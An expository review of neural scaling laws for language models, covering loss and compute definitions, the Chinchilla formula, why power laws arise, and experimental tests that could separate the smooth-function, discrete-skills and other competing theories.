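# Telling apart the competing explanations of neural scaling laws by experiment

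## Scaling laws and the terms used to describe them

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas for how a neural network's error falls as developers add parameters, training data or computing power. For language models the fall follows a power law, which means that each time one of these resources grows by a given factor, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by a fixed fraction. The pattern is regular enough that developers fit it on small models and use the fit to plan large ones. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) ranks it among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. Researchers have offered several conflicting explanations for the pattern.

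*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found power laws in training set size for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then measured how language models' performance varied with model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. It advised using most of any extra compute for larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the earlier Gopher, on over four times as much text with about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher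 on a wide range of tasks, and people now also use its name for the paper's scaling formula.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it uses the tokens so far to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, $L$, measured in nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, $e^L$. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, the same uncertainty as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

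Test loss is the loss on text the model did not see in training. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, so each new batch is mostly text the model has not seen before. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore estimate test loss from the smoothed training loss.

$N$ is the number of parameters, the values inside the network that training adjusts. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, $N$ is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width (the length of the vector the network uses to represent each token). This count excludes the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded them, but Hoffmann and colleagues included them, and the choice affects the fitted numbers.

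$D$ is the number of training tokens. In each training step, an algorithm takes a batch of tokens and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss on that batch. With a single pass through the data, $D$ is the number of steps times the number of tokens per batch, so an experiment that varies only $D$ usually varies training time too.

Compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is approximately $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A developer with a fixed compute budget who adds parameters must therefore train on fewer tokens.

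### The floor under the loss

The loss cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Several words could reasonably follow "she opened the", and even a perfect model can only give each of them its true probability. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, use information theory to describe this. Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the data, which no model can change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. The irreducible loss, $E$, estimates the entropy, and the reducible loss, $L - E$, estimates the divergence.

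Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so researchers can't calculate $E$ for natural language directly. They fit it along with the scaling law's other parameters. For the largest models, the reducible loss is a small difference between two larger numbers, the total loss and $E$, so a slight error in $E$ distorts it badly.

A small reducible loss can still matter a lot. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image-generating models to classify images. They found that classification kept improving with model size, following its own power law, even though the models' generative loss had almost flattened out.

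### The power law in one variable

When data are plentiful and only model size limits the result, the scaling law is

$$L(N) = E + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

Here $N_0$ is a constant that sets the scale and $\alpha_N$ is the parameter exponent. When the model is large enough that only data limit the result, the same form holds with $D$, a constant $D_0$ and the data exponent $\alpha_D$. Researchers fit similar curves for training steps and compute.

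If $\alpha_N = 0.34$, using ten times the parameters multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.34} \approx 0.46$, and using a hundred times the parameters multiplies it by about 0.21. These ratios are the same whether the starting point is a million parameters or a billion. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/0.34}$, or about 7.7, times the parameters, and halving it again takes another factor of 7.7.

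Taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L - E) = \alpha_N \log N_0 - \alpha_N \log N$$

This is a straight line with slope $-\alpha_N$ when both axes are logarithmic. It is a line for the reducible loss only. The total loss bends, because the constant $E$ makes up more and more of it as $N$ grows. The values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, with data assumed unlimited, give a sense of how much:

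| Parameters | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Slope of total loss on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.77 | 2.46 | −0.107 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.04 | −0.059 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.85 | −0.030 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.76 | −0.014 |

A straight line through the first and last of these total losses gives an exponent of about 0.05, a seventh of the true value. The same thing happens with real models, though the error is smaller. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out $E$ changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws with no constant and got exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Those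 exponents are therefore not comparable with exponents from fits that include $E$, and a match with one kind is not evidence for a theory that predicts the other.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues combined the two limits in one formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

$E$ is again the irreducible loss. The term $A/N^{\alpha_N}$ is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained transformer with $N$ parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term $B/D^{\alpha_D}$ is the penalty for finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set the size of each penalty, and the exponents set how fast each one shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five unknowns by matching the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses as closely as possible over all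 their runs, using a rule that gives little weight to outliers. They found $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha_N = 0.34$ and $\alpha_D = 0.28$. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted a reconstruction of the same data and got substantially different values.

With the original numbers, the formula implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a size penalty of 0.05 nats, a data penalty of 0.25, and a predicted total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.08, but its data penalty is only 0.16, so its predicted total loss is lower, at 1.94.

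The exponents also determine how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and tokens. Minimising the formula at fixed compute gives a best model size that grows as $C$ to the power $\alpha_D/(\alpha_N + \alpha_D)$, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 0.46. Their two other methods, which did not use the formula, gave 0.50 and 0.49. An exponent near one half means that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train on far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. The ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards.

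Notation varies between papers, which causes confusion. Hoffmann and colleagues write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the parameter and data exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues write $\alpha_D$ for the *parameter* exponent, where the subscript means that data are held fixed, and $\beta_N$ for the data exponent.

### What a theory of scaling could explain

Any of these formulas can fit well without explaining anything, including why the curve is a power law. If loss fell exponentially instead, most of the benefit of scale would run out early. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the two forms and found that, when they varied the amount of data, the best power law had a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential in every case they studied.

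One open question is what sets the exponent. Hestness and colleagues reviewed earlier theory, most of which predicted that error should fall as a power of dataset size with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. They measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 and found no theory that explained them.

The loss curve alone is not enough to determine what changes inside a network as it grows. A larger model might have more separate skills, approximate a single function more closely, or have cleaner versions of representations that the smaller model already had.

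A theory can answer one of these questions without answering the others. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives both the power law and its exponent from the geometry of the data, without specifying what the network has learned. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) hypothesizes that knowledge comes in discrete chunks and derives the curve from how often each chunk is useful.

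### Why the choice of theory matters

The most practical issue is whether better data or a better architecture can steepen the curve or only lower it. If $\alpha_N = 0.34$, an improvement that halves the coefficient $A$ has the same effect as using 7.7 times as many parameters, at every model size. If the improvement instead raises the exponent to 0.40, a thousandfold increase in parameters reduces the reducible loss to 6.3 per cent of its starting value rather than 9.5 per cent, and the relative advantage keeps growing with model size.

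Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and optimisers shifted their curves without changing the slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that this is true of current language models in general. They argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, that data and architecture change only the coefficients, and that research should concentrate on the coefficients. The more common view is that the exponents come from statistical structure in the data, in which case changing the data might change the slope. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes that view as a leading hypothesis but cautions that exponents can also depend on how the network learns and how researchers preprocess the data.

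Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and that better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. But these estimates are for one fairly small compute budget, and a gain at a single budget could come from a lower coefficient or a larger exponent. Measuring whether the gain grows with scale would distinguish the two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithmic improvements that help little in small training runs and more in large ones.

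The theories also have different implications for whether gains will continue. If loss falls because more text exposes more of the structure of language, a shortage of new text is a serious obstacle. Liu and Gore think the number of optimisation steps limits training, so repeated passes over a sufficiently large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The losses are plotted against release date, so the trend mixes larger training runs with better data and methods and is not a scaling law in the sense above. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed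 that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss, to slow development until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

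Finally, the theories differ on how much interpretability researchers can find when they try to break a network into parts that people can understand. If Michaud and colleagues are right, a larger model does better because it has learned additional items, each useful less often than the last, and a complete account of the model is a list that grows with the model. If larger models mostly represent the same features with less interference, as Liu and Gore's account of width suggests, much of a small model's list might carry over to a larger one. If a network is only approximating a smooth function more and more finely, there may be no natural list to recover.

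## Why many mechanisms produce the same power law

The theories disagree about what a network gains as it grows, but several of them get their power law from the same sum. Suppose a prediction problem has many components, ranked from most to least important. Until the model learns the $k$-th component, that component adds an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the loss. A model that has learned the first $n$ components still pays for all the others:

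$$L - E = c\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx c\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 0.34$, the integral is within 0.2 per cent of the sum once $n$ reaches 100. With that exponent, the first thousand components account for 92 per cent of the total and the first million for 99.2 per cent. The remaining loss comes from a long tail of components that each contribute very little.

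This derivation holds whatever the components are. In the linear models that Bahri and colleagues solve, the components are eigenmodes of a kernel, which are patterns that a learner with fixed features picks up with different strengths. For Michaud and colleagues, they are skills, and $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ is proportional to the share of tokens on which the $k$-th skill helps. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to represent many features in a few dimensions. When the network kept only the most frequent features, its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped, which is the same sum.

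The geometric theory also belongs to this group. Bahri and colleagues point out that a smooth kernel on data of intrinsic dimension $d$ generally has a power-law spectrum with $\alpha$ proportional to $1/d$, so geometry and the kernel spectrum give the same prediction in different terms. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts instead from a linguistic pattern, the power law in word frequencies. It derives a power law for vocabulary growth, then one for the entropy of blocks of text, and then the scaling law.

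The theories differ in how they convert $n$ into parameters. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so $n$ is proportional to $N$ and $\alpha_N = \alpha$. In the network that drops rare features, $n$ is the width. The Chinchilla models' parameter counts grow roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a parameter exponent of 0.34 would need feature frequencies that fall as $k^{-1.86}$ rather than $k^{-1.34}$. The loss curve alone isn't enough to determine which conversion is right.

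### Power laws that need no power law in the data

Sampling noise is the simplest source of a power law. Suppose a learner uses $D$ tosses of a coin to estimate its probability $p$ of landing heads. The mean squared error is $p(1-p)/D$. When the estimate is close to $p$, the excess cross-entropy is the squared error divided by $2p(1-p)$, so $p$ cancels and the expected excess is $1/(2D)$. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that the same $1/D$ scaling holds for virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters, if the loss is quadratic near its minimum. Hutter also analysed a learner that memorises labelled items and errs only on items it has never seen. This learner's error falls as $1/D$ even when item frequencies fall exponentially, so that the data contain no power law.

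*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls every power law with exponent 1 "trivial scaling". Measured exponents for language models are well below 1, so noise that produces trivial scaling can't be the whole explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks whose statistics contain no power law and still got exponents below 1 for data size.

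Geometry can also produce a power law. Two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. If a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, each active feature interferes with the others by about that amount, and the resulting loss falls as 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Averaging gives a similar law for depth. If $\ell$ layers each make a noisy attempt at the same correction and their errors are independent, the squared error of the combined result falls as $1/\ell$. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that most layers of language models behave this way. For training time, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss that falls as time to the power −1/3. The derivation uses only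 the softmax (which turns a network's scores into probabilities), the cross-entropy loss, and a target distribution that puts most of its probability on a few outcomes.

Because many mechanisms produce the same power law, inferring a mechanism from an exponent is risky. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) does this for a family of chemistry models. The fitted parameter exponent was about 1, which the paper takes as a sign that model size affects the loss only through random variation between networks. The data exponent was about 0.54, from which it infers that the data occupy at least 7.4 dimensions. Under Michaud and colleagues' theory, the same 0.54 would imply that the frequencies with which skills are used fall as $k^{-2.17}$. The inference from the parameter exponent is also uncertain, because Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 in parameters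 only for linear models. For deep networks, they predict an exponent of 1 in *width*, or about one half in parameters.

### Sums that resemble a power law

A curve can also follow a power law closely for a while without being one. In Hutter's model each item contributes a term that decays exponentially as data accumulate, quickly for common items and slowly for rare ones. Very few such terms are enough to imitate a power law:

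$$0.037 + \sum_{j=0}^{4} 10^{-0.34j}\, e^{-x/10^{j}} \approx 1.14\,x^{-0.34}$$

The left side, a sum of five exponentials and a constant, stays within 3 per cent of the power law on the right from $x = 1$ to $x = 1{,}000$. By $x = 100{,}000$ it has levelled off at 0.037, while the power law has fallen to 0.023. A fit to measured losses would include the constant in its estimate of the irreducible loss.

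Hutter found the same thing with real text. He used the word frequencies in the first 20,469 words of a book to calculate how the memorising learner's error would fall. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at moderate amounts of data. With more data, the error fell faster than the fit because the sample has a finite number of distinct words and the learner eventually sees them all.

The average loss also looks smooth if each skill appears suddenly but thousands of them appear at different model sizes. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that the underlying learning is gradual, and a power law that fits two or three orders of magnitude is weak evidence that it will fit the next two.

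### Three theories with one exponent

Three rival accounts can each produce an exponent close to Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) predicts an exponent of about $4/d$ for a network that fits a smooth function on $d$-dimensional data, which is 0.333 if the data has twelve dimensions. The account based on skills gives 0.340 if the $k$-th most used skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.34}$. The architectural account gives one third because parameters grow as width squared times depth, so 1/width and 1/depth both fall as $N^{-1/3}$ when width and depth grow in proportion.

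Two of the three curves are therefore identical, and the remaining comparison is between 0.340 and 0.333. If both curves start from the Chinchilla formula's reducible loss at 100 million parameters, they run as follows:

| Parameters | Skills, exponent 0.340 (nats) | 12 dimensions or architecture, exponent 0.333 (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.005 |
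| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.005 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.003 |

After a thousandfold increase in parameters, the reducible losses differ by 4.7 per cent and the total losses by 0.2 per cent. Even this overstates the gap, because the irreducible loss and the coefficient are not known in advance and have to be fitted. Lowering the irreducible loss by 0.006 nats and adjusting the coefficient brings the curves within 0.0017 nats of each other over the whole range, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the total loss for most of these model sizes. By comparison, when Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width and depth, the average misfit was 0.4 per cent.

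An experiment would have to measure the exponent to about ±0.003 to separate the two exponents by two standard errors. Liu and colleagues, in their work on superposition, use 0.35 ± 0.02 for the Chinchilla models. Cutting that error to a sixth would take about 36 times as many runs of the same quality, if their errors are independent.

Measuring the parameter exponent more precisely would not show which explanation is right. An intrinsic dimension need not be a whole number, and 11.8 dimensions would give an exponent of 0.34. The frequency exponent in the skills theory can likewise be set to match any result. Of the three, only the architectural account predicts a specific value, and its supporting measurements are imprecise. The fits to the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. If every model had the best shape for its size, those ranges would allow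 a parameter exponent from about 0.30 to 0.39.

### Statistical tests for power laws

Other sciences have long dealt with doubtful power laws. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that researchers can rarely, if ever, be certain that a quantity follows a power law. At most, they can show that the data are consistent with one and perhaps rule out some alternatives.

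The traditional way to estimate a power law's exponent is to plot a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The fitted line gave an exponent of 1.5 for whole-number data and either 1.39 or 1.19 for continuous data, depending on bin width. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable, gave 2.49 and 2.50, respectively.

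Their method is to estimate the exponent and the point above which the power law holds, check whether the data deviate from the fit by more than chance would explain, and then compare the power law with other candidate formulas. They applied it to 24 data sets that people had conjectured to follow power laws. Some were consistent with the conjecture, and the tests ruled it out for others.

These methods are for probability distributions, such as the sizes of cities, whereas a scaling law relates two measured quantities. They apply directly to the skills theory, which assumes that use frequencies follow a power law. For loss curves, only the comparison with alternatives carries over. Barkeshli and colleagues made such a comparison with an exponential. It favoured the power law less strongly when they varied model size than when they varied the data, with a squared error 5 to 100 times smaller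 for the power law in every case but one. But an exponential is easy to beat. A harder test would use the formulas that competing theories produce, including the power laws with small logarithmic corrections that Michaud and colleagues derive under some of their assumptions.

The data also cover too narrow a range. A common rule of thumb is that evidence for a power law should follow a straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on *both* axes. With an exponent of 0.34, a hundredfold fall in reducible loss takes about 760,000 times as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and the reducible loss falls by a factor of only about six over that range.

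### Predictions that could separate the theories

Michaud wrote in a January 2026 essay that no clean experiment could yet falsify the quanta hypothesis, his own theory, and that rival theories often lack distinct predictions. He appeals to "strong inference", the method that the biophysicist John Platt recommended in 1964. In this method, researchers list the competing hypotheses, run an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeat the process with those that remain.

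Liu and colleagues trained shallow networks to imitate deeper ones and found two mechanisms that could both produce a loss proportional to 1/depth. One was averaging over similar layers. The other was following a smooth path in small steps, when training had not yet finished. With longer training, the exponent for the smooth path rose towards 3, which distinguished the two. In language models, they found that successive layers made nearly unrelated changes, as in the averaging networks. They concede that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

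*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers another candidate theory for language models. It ties the data exponent to the prediction horizon, the number of preceding tokens that a model has enough data to use well. The four theories lead to different predictions for the tests below. Some of these predictions have been published, and others follow from the theories' assumptions.

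| Test | Smooth function | Discrete skills | Longer context | Architecture and loss function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter and data exponents | Equal | $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$, so 0.34 goes with 0.25 | Data exponent only, from measured statistics of text | Both about 1/3 |
| Different training data | Exponents change with intrinsic dimension | Exponents change with use frequencies | Data exponent changes with how correlations fade over distance | Coefficients change, exponents stay |
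| More steps on the same data | Gains stop once the model fits the data | Gains stop when rare skills have too few examples | Dataset size limits the horizon | Loss keeps falling if the dataset is large and varied |
| Different architecture | Mostly changes coefficients | Mostly changes coefficients | Little change if the model can use the context | Exponents can change |
| Images and other kinds of data | Exponents differ with dimension | Exponents differ with use frequencies | Exponents differ with correlations | Same exponents under the same conditions |
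| Loss on a single token | Gradual fall | One or more sharp drops | Fall when the horizon reaches the relevant words | Gradual fall |
| Breaks in the curve | Where the data's effective dimension changes | Where the frequency curve changes slope | Where correlations change or the context window ends | Where a different limit takes over |
| Internal features | No fixed list | Larger models add to the smaller models' list | No clear prediction | Mostly the same features, with less overlap |
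| Skills and facts | No clear prediction | Number grows in proportion to $N$, most frequent first | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

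## The view that larger networks approximate a smooth function more finely

The smooth-function theory treats training as regression, which means fitting a curve to data points. Each input is a point in some space, and the right output changes smoothly as the point moves. Extra parameters or data let the network follow those changes in finer detail. Sharma and Kaplan built their version from textbook results in statistics.

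### Why the exponent should be about 4/d

Suppose the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. We divide it into $N$ small cubes of width $s$ and use one parameter in each to store a constant that approximates the target function there. Then $N = s^{-d}$, so $s = N^{-1/d}$. A smooth function changes across a small cube by at most an amount proportional to $s$, so the squared error is at most proportional to $s^2$, or $N^{-2/d}$.

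A linear function in each cube does better. It takes $d+1$ parameters per cube instead of one, which changes the coefficient but not the exponent. It matches the target's slope and leaves only the error from its curvature, which is proportional to $s^2$. Squaring that error gives

$$L - E \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the width of the cubes divides this loss by 16 in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, each halving takes 4 times as many parameters, so the exponent is 2. In twelve dimensions, it takes 4,096 times as many, so the exponent is one third. This would also explain why the power law holds over such a wide range of model sizes, since even a modest gain in resolution takes several orders of magnitude more parameters when $d$ is large.

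Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan expect a 4 in the exponent rather than a 2. A network can have far more pieces than parameters, but it can't adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take the number of parameters, $N$, as the effective number of cells. The argument also applies to cross-entropy, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is proportional to the square of the error when the error is small.

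Images have thousands of pixels, and if $d$ were that large, the exponent would be close to zero. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that networks map their inputs to a curved space with far fewer dimensions, the data manifold, and that $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of this manifold. This dimension depends on the task as well as the data, since a network only needs to keep the features that affect its predictions.

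### Tests with a known dimension

To test the formula on data whose dimension they could set, Sharma and Kaplan used a "teacher", a fixed network with random weights, to define the target function. The teacher had 20 inputs, and they set all but $k$ of them to zero, with $k$ running from 2 to 19. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teacher, using fresh random inputs so that data never ran short. For each $k$, they measured $\alpha_N$ from the slope of the students' losses.

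They measured $d$ separately, from 12,000 activation vectors in each student's last hidden layer. For each vector, they found the two nearest neighbours and divided the distance to the second by the distance to the first. In $d$ dimensions, the share of points with a ratio above $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions. On artificial data, the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated $d$ beyond that.

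The measured dimension was close to $4/\alpha_N$ across the whole range, for both squared error and cross-entropy. It varied by only about 10 per cent between small and large students, which matters because the derivation assumes that $d$ stays the same as the network grows. The number of active inputs, $k$, matched less closely, at about $5.5/\alpha_N$. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers were too close to linear to make full use of their inputs. When they picked the least linear of 5,000 teachers, for $k$ up to 9, the constant fell to 4.6.

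Changing the loss function gave a test that separates the theories better than a match between two fitted numbers. If the loss is the error raised to the power $p$, the same derivation predicts $\alpha_N = 2p/d$, which Sharma and Kaplan confirmed with a teacher of about seven dimensions. Under the theory of discrete skills, $p$ should change how much each missing skill adds to the loss but not how often the skill is needed, so the exponent should stay the same.

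These experiments are good evidence that networks can work as the theory describes. But the targets were smooth functions of evenly spread inputs, so they met the theory's assumptions by design.

### Tokens and algorithms

Text doesn't obviously meet those assumptions. Tokens are discrete, there is no continuous path from one sentence to another, and inserting "not" can reverse what should come next. Sharma and Kaplan locate the manifold in the network's activations, which are continuous, and include only the features needed to predict the next token. The predicted probabilities could vary smoothly over that space even though the text does not. This makes the theory applicable to language, but it also means that nobody can determine $d$ without first training a network. Their measurement on GPT-2 gave at least 90 dimensions, while the exponent implied about 53.

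Language models also learn procedures. A network that has learned the algorithm for long addition gets new sums right however far they are from its training examples, without needing smaller cells. Sharma and Kaplan's derivation allows for this to some extent, because it only puts an upper limit on the loss. They expect the loss to be near that limit for a generic smooth function, but it can fall much faster for a function with simple structure, so the general prediction is $\alpha_N \gtrsim 4/d$.

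They tested one kind of structure, a target made by adding the outputs of separate teachers. On its own, a teacher with three inputs had a measured dimension of 2.98 and a $4/\alpha_N$ of 3.3, and a teacher with six had 5.31 and 4.9. When teachers were combined, the measured dimension of the data was roughly the sum of the parts, but $4/\alpha_N$ matched only the largest part. The students had apparently learned each part separately, which takes far fewer parameters than dividing up the whole space.

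A sum of separate functions is still very different from an algorithm. The inequality also makes the theory harder to refute, because only a dimension reliably *below* $4/\alpha_N$ would contradict it. GPT-2's 90 dimensions are compatible with the theory. The theory doesn't predict the exponent for language without an independent way to tell how much structure a target has.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

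Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data in a 2021 paper, published in PNAS in 2024. They considered a very large network that fits all $D$ of its training examples. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. If the network and the target agree at that example and both are smooth, they can't differ much at the new point. With only weak assumptions about smoothness, this gives an upper limit on the loss proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. For networks that are accurate piecewise linear approximations, they expect an exponent of at least $4/d$.

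This scaling is called resolution-limited because the loss depends on how finely the parameters or examples divide the manifold. A different kind of scaling appears when both data and parameters are limited. A small network trained on more and more data approaches the lowest loss possible for its size. The remaining gap comes from random variation in the sample, so this scaling is called variance-limited.

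| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | How the loss approaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | As $1/D$ |
| Width | A small dataset | Variance-limited | As 1/width |
| Data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | As $D^{-\alpha_D}$, with $\alpha_D$ proportional to $1/d$ |
| Parameters | A very large dataset | Resolution-limited | As $N^{-\alpha_N}$, with $\alpha_N$ proportional to $1/d$ |

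The limit in the variance-limited rows is a plateau set by the fixed resource, usually well above the irreducible loss. The exponent of 1 requires only that the network's behaviour converges smoothly as data or width goes to infinity. To test this, Bahri and colleagues trained networks of about a thousand parameters on much larger datasets, and networks between 64 and 11,585 units wide on 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. Because the smoothness condition is so weak, these results don't help choose between theories of the smaller exponents found in language models.

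In experiments with teacher networks that had two to nine inputs, the exponents for resolution-limited scaling with data were close to $4/d$. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

### From dimension to kernel spectrum

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A learner with a fixed kernel predicts the output for a new input from the outputs of similar training examples. Each of the kernel's eigenmodes, the patterns mentioned earlier, has a strength called its eigenvalue. Patterns that change slowly across the input space usually have large eigenvalues, so the learner needs few examples to learn them, while fine detail has small eigenvalues and needs more examples. Extremely wide neural networks with a suitable initialisation learn in this way, with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel.

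Bahri and colleagues use a theorem about smooth kernels to connect this list to geometry. If a kernel on a $d$-dimensional space has $t$ continuous derivatives, its $n$-th eigenvalue can be no larger than a constant times

$$n^{-(1+t/d)}$$

The reason is easiest to see when the patterns are waves. In $d$ dimensions, about $q^d$ waves have a frequency of $q$ or less, so the $n$-th wave in order of frequency has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. Smoothness makes the strength of a wave fall at least as fast as $q^{-(d+t)}$, which is $n^{-(1+t/d)}$. With more dimensions, there are more waves at each frequency, so this bound falls more slowly as $n$ grows.

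If the eigenvalues fall no faster than the theorem requires, the tail sum gives a loss exponent of $t/d$. That condition is an assumption about typical kernels, and real data could violate it.

### Models with exact solutions

For a fixed kernel, theorists can calculate the whole learning curve. They need two lists: the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and the coefficients $w_k$ that say how much of each pattern the target contains. Suppose both lists follow power laws,

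$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-b}, \qquad \lambda_k w_k^2 \propto k^{-a}$$

where $\lambda_k w_k^2$ is the loss from leaving pattern $k$ out. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, found that the data exponent is then

$$\alpha_D = \min(a-1,\ 2b)$$

With $D$ examples, the learner has learned roughly the first $D$ patterns, and the remaining patterns contribute a loss of $D^{-(a-1)}$. The exponent $2b$ applies only when the target has so little fine detail that small remaining errors in the broad patterns dominate the loss.

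They ran an unusually direct test on real data. They calculated the kernel's eigenvalues and the labels' coefficients from 8,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, then used these to predict the learning curve without fitting an exponent to the losses. The prediction agreed with the results of both kernel regression and a trained neural network. They also found that networks learned broad patterns first. One four-layer network needed about 200 examples to start learning a degree-2 pattern (built from products of two inputs) and made no progress on degree 4 in the range they tested.

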